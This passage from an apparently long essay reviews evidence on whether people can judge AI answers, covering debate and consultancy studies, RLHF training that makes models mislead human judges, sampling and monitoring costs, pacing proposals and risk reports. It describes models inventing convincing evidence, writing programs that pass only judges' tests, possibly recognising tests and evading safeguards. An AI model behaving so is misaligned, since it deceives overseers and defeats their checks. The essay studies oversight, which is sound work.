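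Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both, three quarters of the model's answers were right. In the first experiment, 192 people spent about seven minutes on each of four questions and could question the model freely. Their accuracy rose from about 56 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the model's answers. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

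In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model gave a wrong one. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. People would have fewer contradictions to catch if a model's mistakes were consistent.

The second experiment allowed more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right most of the time. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. This group got 73 per cent right and the other group 74 per cent, so neither did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

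The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. On average, they assigned a higher probability to the correct answer after the research than before. But this would happen even if they had learned nothing from the research and had only become more confident in GPT-4, which was right three-quarters of the time.

### Judging debates and consultancies

Recchia and colleagues' participants mostly dealt with a single source. In debate, the judge hears two advisers defend opposite answers. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, who defends the wrong answer half of the time.

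The first tests of debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. Judges did about as well without the arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and found the same result.

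Two later studies used science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which software confirmed were genuine. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges, including 12 members of a university debating team, and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only language models as debaters and had 21 trained human judges, who had no time limit.

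Carro and colleagues used factual questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Some of their 507 participants read a debate of six speeches, each at most 100 words long, and others read or took part in a consultancy.

| Study | Advisers | Judges without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
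| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% | 58% |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4 in the 2023 study, partly because GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. As a debater, it quoted less than half as much evidence per round as people did, and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

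The high scores in the story studies show that debate can make up for missing information, but they provide little evidence that it can make up for a gap in ability. The stories that Michael and colleagues used averaged 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read, so a judge with unlimited time could just read the story. Carro and colleagues' judges had no text behind the debate and no confirmed quotations. Their accuracy improved significantly, but only from below the 50 per cent expected from guessing to a little above it.

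Michael and colleagues' analysis of the judges' mistakes shows where more time might help. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could reply. Another round might have corrected some of these mistakes. The most common problem in the wrong consultancy verdicts was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultancies already averaged four rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates, so it is less clear that a fifth would have helped. These findings come from only about 25 mistakes in each format.

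Other ways of giving judges more to do had little effect. Khan and colleagues let some judges comment and ask questions after each round, but those judges were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished debate. Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it. Accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Combining the judges' separate votes, giving more weight to confident ones, resulted in 65 per cent accuracy.

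Judges of a debate also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each spent about 15 minutes judging one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to influence how judges saw the rest. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, which defended the true culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

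Participants had to spend a minimum time on each speech, so skimming probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, Liu and colleagues used only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so tricks that weren't selected this way might work less well.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce such tricks by accident. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually with an automated system standing in for those people.

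In one part of the study, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. A pilot study had shown that people typically write two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In the other part, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, which they could consult. The researchers tried two rewards for this task, one that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

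| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The judges worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs as on the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

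Training changed the kind of mistake the model made. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge tried, but afterwards they could pass every test the judge tried. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests for its problem, whereas the untrained model's program passed 58 per cent but was easier to recognise as wrong. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on testing them. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself.

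More time would probably have exposed many of these mistakes, because people without a time limit had set the standard for a correct answer. They had written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, and three to five people had decided the correct answer to each reading question after studying the passage for as long as they liked.

The first reading reward imitated the judgements of people in Khan and colleagues' study, who had no time limit but had not read the story. Training on that reward still made wrong answers more convincing. This may be because an imitation of a judge is easier to fool than the judge, but it is also plausible that extra time does little to protect people who lack the evidence.

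### Chess with dishonest advisers

A few chess players tried an informal test of deliberate deception. A weaker player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The advisers discussed each move with the player, who then chose. Each game had a three-hour limit.

The player won the first game after about two and a half hours, but the win is limited evidence that the player could judge the advice. At the end, the player thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The dishonest advisers had begun by recommending good moves to win trust, and one of them accidentally talked the player out of a mistake that the honest adviser had suggested. Later the honest adviser recommended a winning pawn move, but the player rejected it because it looked so suspicious. The computer also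 gave away a pawn for nothing.

In the second game, the player was new to chess, the advisers were much stronger than those in the first, and the computer won. The honest adviser warned that capturing a rook would be a terrible blunder, but a dishonest adviser recommended it, and the player, worried about the clock, captured it immediately. The player said afterwards that they had been sure this adviser was lying. They had also misunderstood the notation several times and had not realised there were two liars.

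Two games prove very little, but the second shows one way that time matters. With another hour, a novice could have set up the position after the capture and asked both sides to play it out. GoteNoSente, who commented on the experiment, offered to take part at one move a day. At that rate, the second game, which lasted 34 moves, would have taken about a month. GoteNoSente also suspected that chess programs would help dishonest advisers set deeper traps and honest advisers refute them, but was unsure which effect would be greater. The organiser never arranged a third game.

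Players can also do worse by trusting advice too little. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice Evidence from Chess Players* describes an experiment at tournaments in Lebanon in 2023. For each of 20 positions, players chose one of four evaluations, saw an adviser's evaluation, and then chose again. One adviser, an International Master, was stronger than all the players and evaluated 75 per cent of the positions correctly. The players tended to stick with their first answers, and the weakest players lost the most by ignoring good advice.

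### When more time helps

When people in a study choose how long to take, it is hard to tell how the extra time affects their accuracy. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who took more than 34 seconds to judge a possibly false or AI-generated item were more accurate than those who answered faster. But in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people who took longer to decide whether a photograph was real were less accurate, probably because they spent longer on the images they could not work out.

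Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning how much time people get. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) did this with pictures. People recognised 72 per cent of AI-generated images after looking for one second and 82 per cent after 20 seconds. With real photographs, they stopped improving at about five seconds. The AI-generated images contained flaws that people could see if they kept looking, but spotting a flaw such as a sixth finger is very different from checking an argument.

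Whether extra time helps depends on how many of the flaws people can find. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers. In 900 of them, a judge has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in each ten minutes of checking. In the other 100, the judge never finds the flaw because it depends on a concept the judge lacks. After ten minutes, the judge still accepts about 550 of the wrong answers. After an hour, the judge has missed only about 14 of the 900 findable flaws, and so accepts about 114 wrong answers.

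Now suppose that training on approval has reversed the proportions, because answers with findable flaws earned less reward. The judge accepts 950 wrong answers after ten minutes and about 902 after an hour, so the same extra effort now achieves almost nothing. The judge may also feel more confident after the hour, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did.

A flaw can be hard to find without being impossible to find. Training a model on the verdicts of judges who have ten minutes favours flaws that take longer than that to find, and someone with a day might catch most of them. The flaws in Wen and colleagues' programs seem to be of this kind, since a larger set of tests exposes them. But if developers trained the model on the verdicts of people who had a day, the surviving mistakes would tend to take more than a day to find. Time therefore helps a judge most when they have more of it than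 the people whose verdicts trained the model. Nobody knows how many of a superhuman AI's persuasive mistakes people could find with enough time and how many they could never find.

### What a longer experiment would need

An experiment could partly test whether more time helps people judge AI answers by giving them between an hour and six months to judge the same answers. Researchers would have to assign the time at random and keep people working until it ran out, because otherwise the judges with the hardest answers would take the longest or drop out. They would also need questions whose answers they knew but the judges could not look up, such as unpublished laboratory results or theorems with unpublished formal proofs.

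The wrong answers should include both a model's ordinary mistakes and wrong answers from a model trained to convince judges who had a fixed amount of time. If judges' accuracy rose with time on the ordinary mistakes but not on the persuasive ones, that would be good evidence that selecting for persuasiveness had left flaws people could not find. Another group should study the subject for the same number of months without seeing the AI's argument, to show whether the argument helped or misled the others.

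At each stage, the judges would give a probability that the answer was right, and the researchers would compare the judges' accuracy with the accuracy of always trusting the AI. The researchers should also ask the judges to apply the AI's reasoning to a new case, because a judge might learn to recognise wrong answers by their style without understanding any of the right ones.

Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, researchers need about 150 independent judgements in each group. Each group would need 150 hours of work if a judgement took an hour, but 150,000 hours, or 75 working years, if it took six months of full-time work (about 1,000 hours). Each judge could assess several answers in the same field to save on training, but those judgements would not be independent, since one misconception could spoil all of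 them.

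## What this means for the oversight of AI

Oversight means judging an AI's outputs or conduct in order to correct, train or stop it. Overseers have to decide now, without waiting for a long experiment to show how reliable their judgement is. They need good grounds for the claims they act on, but they don't always have to understand why those claims are true.

### What an overseer has to understand

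Suppose an AI writes a program to control a dam's floodgates, and the program saves water in a way that no engineer can explain. The engineers can use a proof assistant to verify that the program never releases more than 500 cubic metres a second. They can measure the savings, so they don't need to know how the program achieves them. But someone has to know whether 500 cubic metres a second would flood the village downstream, and what assumptions the proof depends on, such as that the sensors work.

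The engineers need to understand the program better if they want to rely on it in conditions they have not checked. Ten years of measurements in ordinary weather are weak evidence of what the program will do in a severe drought. An engineer who knew why the program saved water might be able to predict that.

Verification is therefore enough when it covers everything the decision depends on. People can come closer to full coverage for some kinds of output than for others.

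| Kind of output | Suitable check | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally checkable, such as a proof | A proof assistant checks the steps and people read the statement | Minutes of computing, plus hours or weeks of reading definitions | The statement may not express what people meant |
| Testable at low risk, such as a protein that should bind to a target | A small experiment | Often weeks of laboratory work | Harm that the experiment does not measure or that appears later |
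| Divisible into checkable parts, such as a review of 200 studies | Several people judge separate parts, or two AI systems debate the answer | Many expert hours, plus the work of dividing and recombining | Context lost in the division, and misconceptions that the reviewers share |
| None of these, such as a plan for training a much more capable AI | Experts judge the whole argument, and people act in small steps they can reverse | Months or years, and the benefits lost by waiting | Persuasive mistakes, hidden aims and harm that nobody can reverse |

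Extra work can make part of an output easier to check. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, wants AI systems that do consequential reasoning to put the claims a decision depends on into a form that a machine can check. Park accepts that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly worded question.

Attempts to formalise one AI result show how this can go wrong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When a research team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the type checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a formal proof by assuming the two deepest theorems it needed. Assuming theorems is acceptable if readers know about the assumptions and have other reasons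 to believe them.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 1,000 important arguments a day, and an expert needs ten hours to judge each one. Judging them all would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 experts working eight-hour days with no days off. A second independent reader for every argument would double that to 2,500. If the systems' output doubled every year, the company would need 40,000 experts after five years, even with one reader per argument.

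Reading a random sample costs much less. The systems produce 30,000 arguments in a 30-day month, and about 13 people could read 300 of them. If 1 per cent of the arguments are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty argument is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Checking a sample can show that faults are common, but it removes few of them. On average, the sample would contain three of the month's 300 faulty arguments, and people might act on the other 297. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare but disastrous faults. If only one argument in 10,000 is faulty, the chance that the sample includes one drops to 3 per cent.

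The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a fault when they read it. If they recognise only one fault in ten, the chance that they notice any in the sample falls from 95 to 26 per cent, and they would have to read about 3,000 arguments to bring it back to 95. If recognising the fault depends on a concept they lack, even reading all 30,000 would not reveal it, and they would be falsely reassured.

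Overseers could estimate how many faults their reviewers recognise by planting some in the sample. But overseers can plant only the kinds of faults they already know about, so the estimate would probably be too high.

### Slowing down so that people can catch up

If overseers cannot keep up with AI systems, developers could slow the systems' progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. Nobody could use such a model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

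Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could grow. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

A full-time reviewer works about 340 hours in 60 days and 510 hours in 90. If each argument takes ten hours to judge, 100 reviewers could judge roughly 3,400 arguments in 60 days or 5,100 in 90. AI systems producing 1,000 arguments a day would write 60,000 or 90,000 in that time, so the reviewers could judge less than 6 per cent of them.

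Ninety days could be enough to understand one important argument. Experts worked out the quasi-Riemann proof in 13 days, but it used mathematics they already knew. Nobody could learn an unfamiliar field in ninety days, or find out what a drug does over thirty years.

The wait would be more useful for testing the model itself. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for a preliminary assessment published in September. It also had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of Anthropic's staff. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators about 43 to 64 business days, so they could run many more tests and investigate surprising results.

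A waiting period gives people time to decide how far to trust a new model, but it doesn't give them more time to follow the model's later work. The new model could not work on its successor during the wait, so people would not yet have any of that reasoning to study. Evaluators could give it practice problems, but its real research would begin afterwards and might proceed as fast as before.

Critics also think the proposed waits are too short. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's organisation and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These forecasts are very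 uncertain, but they suggest that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

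### Acting only on reasoning that people can follow

Overseers could instead refuse to act on any reasoning that people have not followed, but this is too strict as a general rule. It would stop mathematicians from using the Riemann hypothesis until someone had read the whole proof, even though computers have already checked every step. It would also require the 1,250 reviewers.

Companies that kept to the rule would fall behind competitors that did not, which would tempt them to count reading an AI-written summary as following the argument. The rule also protects less than it seems to, because a system with a hidden aim can give true reasons for its advice and leave out the one that mattered.

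It makes more sense for people to insist on following the reasoning only when they can neither test a decision safely nor reverse it, and to rely on other checks for the rest. Allowing an AI to design its successor and start training it without review would be a clear case. Park worries that institutions will come to depend on systems that are usually right, until nobody can ask what a system optimised or what evidence it left out. If people wait until then to demand reasoning they can follow, they may find it very hard to manage without the system's advice.

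### Letting trusted AI systems check others

AI systems can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need about 40,000 working years to read them all. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those.

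A checker may correctly judge everything it reads and still miss incidents in material it never reads. Anthropic's earlier search, which used an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. The agent missed a group of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth, and Anthropic noticed those transcripts only while gathering material to share with METR. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

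People also have to check false alarms. The test of GPT-6 Astra as a monitor allowed a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a monitor would flag 138,000 of 9.2 million harmless transcripts. One person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 11 working years to check them.

The more fundamental objection is that people need a reason to trust the checker. The checker and the system it checks may share blind spots or cooperate, as two debaters might. A weaker model that people know well reduces this risk but may miss a stronger system's mistakes.

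Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a mathematical limit on trusted systems. Their definitions are strict:

- An accurate system never gives a false answer, although it may reply that it doesn't know.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level reasoning system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

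According to the theorem, no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that judges whether programs always stop, and a program G that refers to A's judgement.

1. G asks A whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately.
2. If A answered yes, it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers yes.
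3. Since A does not answer yes, G always stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G stops. But A cannot give that answer, so people can solve a problem that A cannot. This version assumes that A always finishes and never varies its answer, and the full proof removes both assumptions. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar limits for planning, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

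The theorem has little direct effect on everyday oversight. G is a program built to defeat one particular system, A, which could still outperform people on almost every problem they care about. A second accurate system could give the right answer about G, because G queries only A, although someone could write another program that queries both. Real overseers also don't require that a system never make a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their result does not rule out weaker forms of accuracy and trust that would be useful in practice.

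The distinction between accuracy and trust matters more for oversight. People who use G to show that they can solve a problem that A cannot are assuming that A is accurate. If it isn't, G may run forever, and their proof fails. Similarly, when people let one AI approve another's work, their safety depends on how strong their evidence about the approving AI is.

### Relying on tested outcomes

That evidence usually comes from tests, which people can also use to judge an AI without following any of its reasoning. This works well for protein binders, but a test of a dangerous ability can be too easy to show the ability's limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do without developing harder tasks.

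Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic also lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

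The *Risk Report* assesses how likely Anthropic's models are to cause a catastrophe because of misalignment. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic rated the risk low, after rating it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

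Such an argument gives less support to its conclusion if its parts tend to fail together. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being severely misaligned, and the safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But a model that can hide its misalignment from tests may also be good at evading safeguards, and then the chance of both could be close to 10 per cent.

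Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

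People can accept that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe without knowing its aims, so relying on that weakness was a sensible way to judge safety without full understanding. But this argument becomes less convincing as models become more capable. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

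METR had much more access for the November review, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other experts cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Cotra argues that nobody can develop proper safety standards while the evidence depends on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

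### Keeping people able to judge

All four responses depend on people with enough expertise to recognise a fault, choose a test or question a checker. Park argues that society could lose these people because AI seems to make them unnecessary, and describes cuts to American mathematics research and doctoral programmes. George Washington University, for example, admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. The causes were mostly financial, but Park thinks another was the belief that machines can now do the mathematics.

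Trained people can see things in an AI that others would miss. Researchers analysed a small neural network that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle, using a standard tool called the Fourier transform. They recognised the method because they already knew the mathematics, and someone without that training could have studied the same numbers for years without seeing a pattern.

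One reply is that AI tutors could train new experts when society needs them. Park answers that mathematical judgement comes from years of practice under people who already have it, and that nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching videos. That answer underestimates what a good AI tutor might do, since a tutor, unlike a video, can set problems and correct mistakes. But if the only people able to judge an AI had learned their field from AI systems, they might share those systems' misconceptions. Park also gives little evidence that mathematicians would be especially good at judging AI in medicine or military planning, where the hard questions are often about facts.

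Maintaining a group of experts takes far fewer new people each year than creating one. If reviewers work for 30 years, a staff of 1,250 needs about 42 new people a year. If training takes seven years, about 290 people would be in training at any time. If training stopped for ten years, a third of the reviewers would retire without replacements, and the first new reviewers would not be ready until seven years after training resumed. A 90-day wait could give existing experts time to study a model, but it is too short to train new experts.
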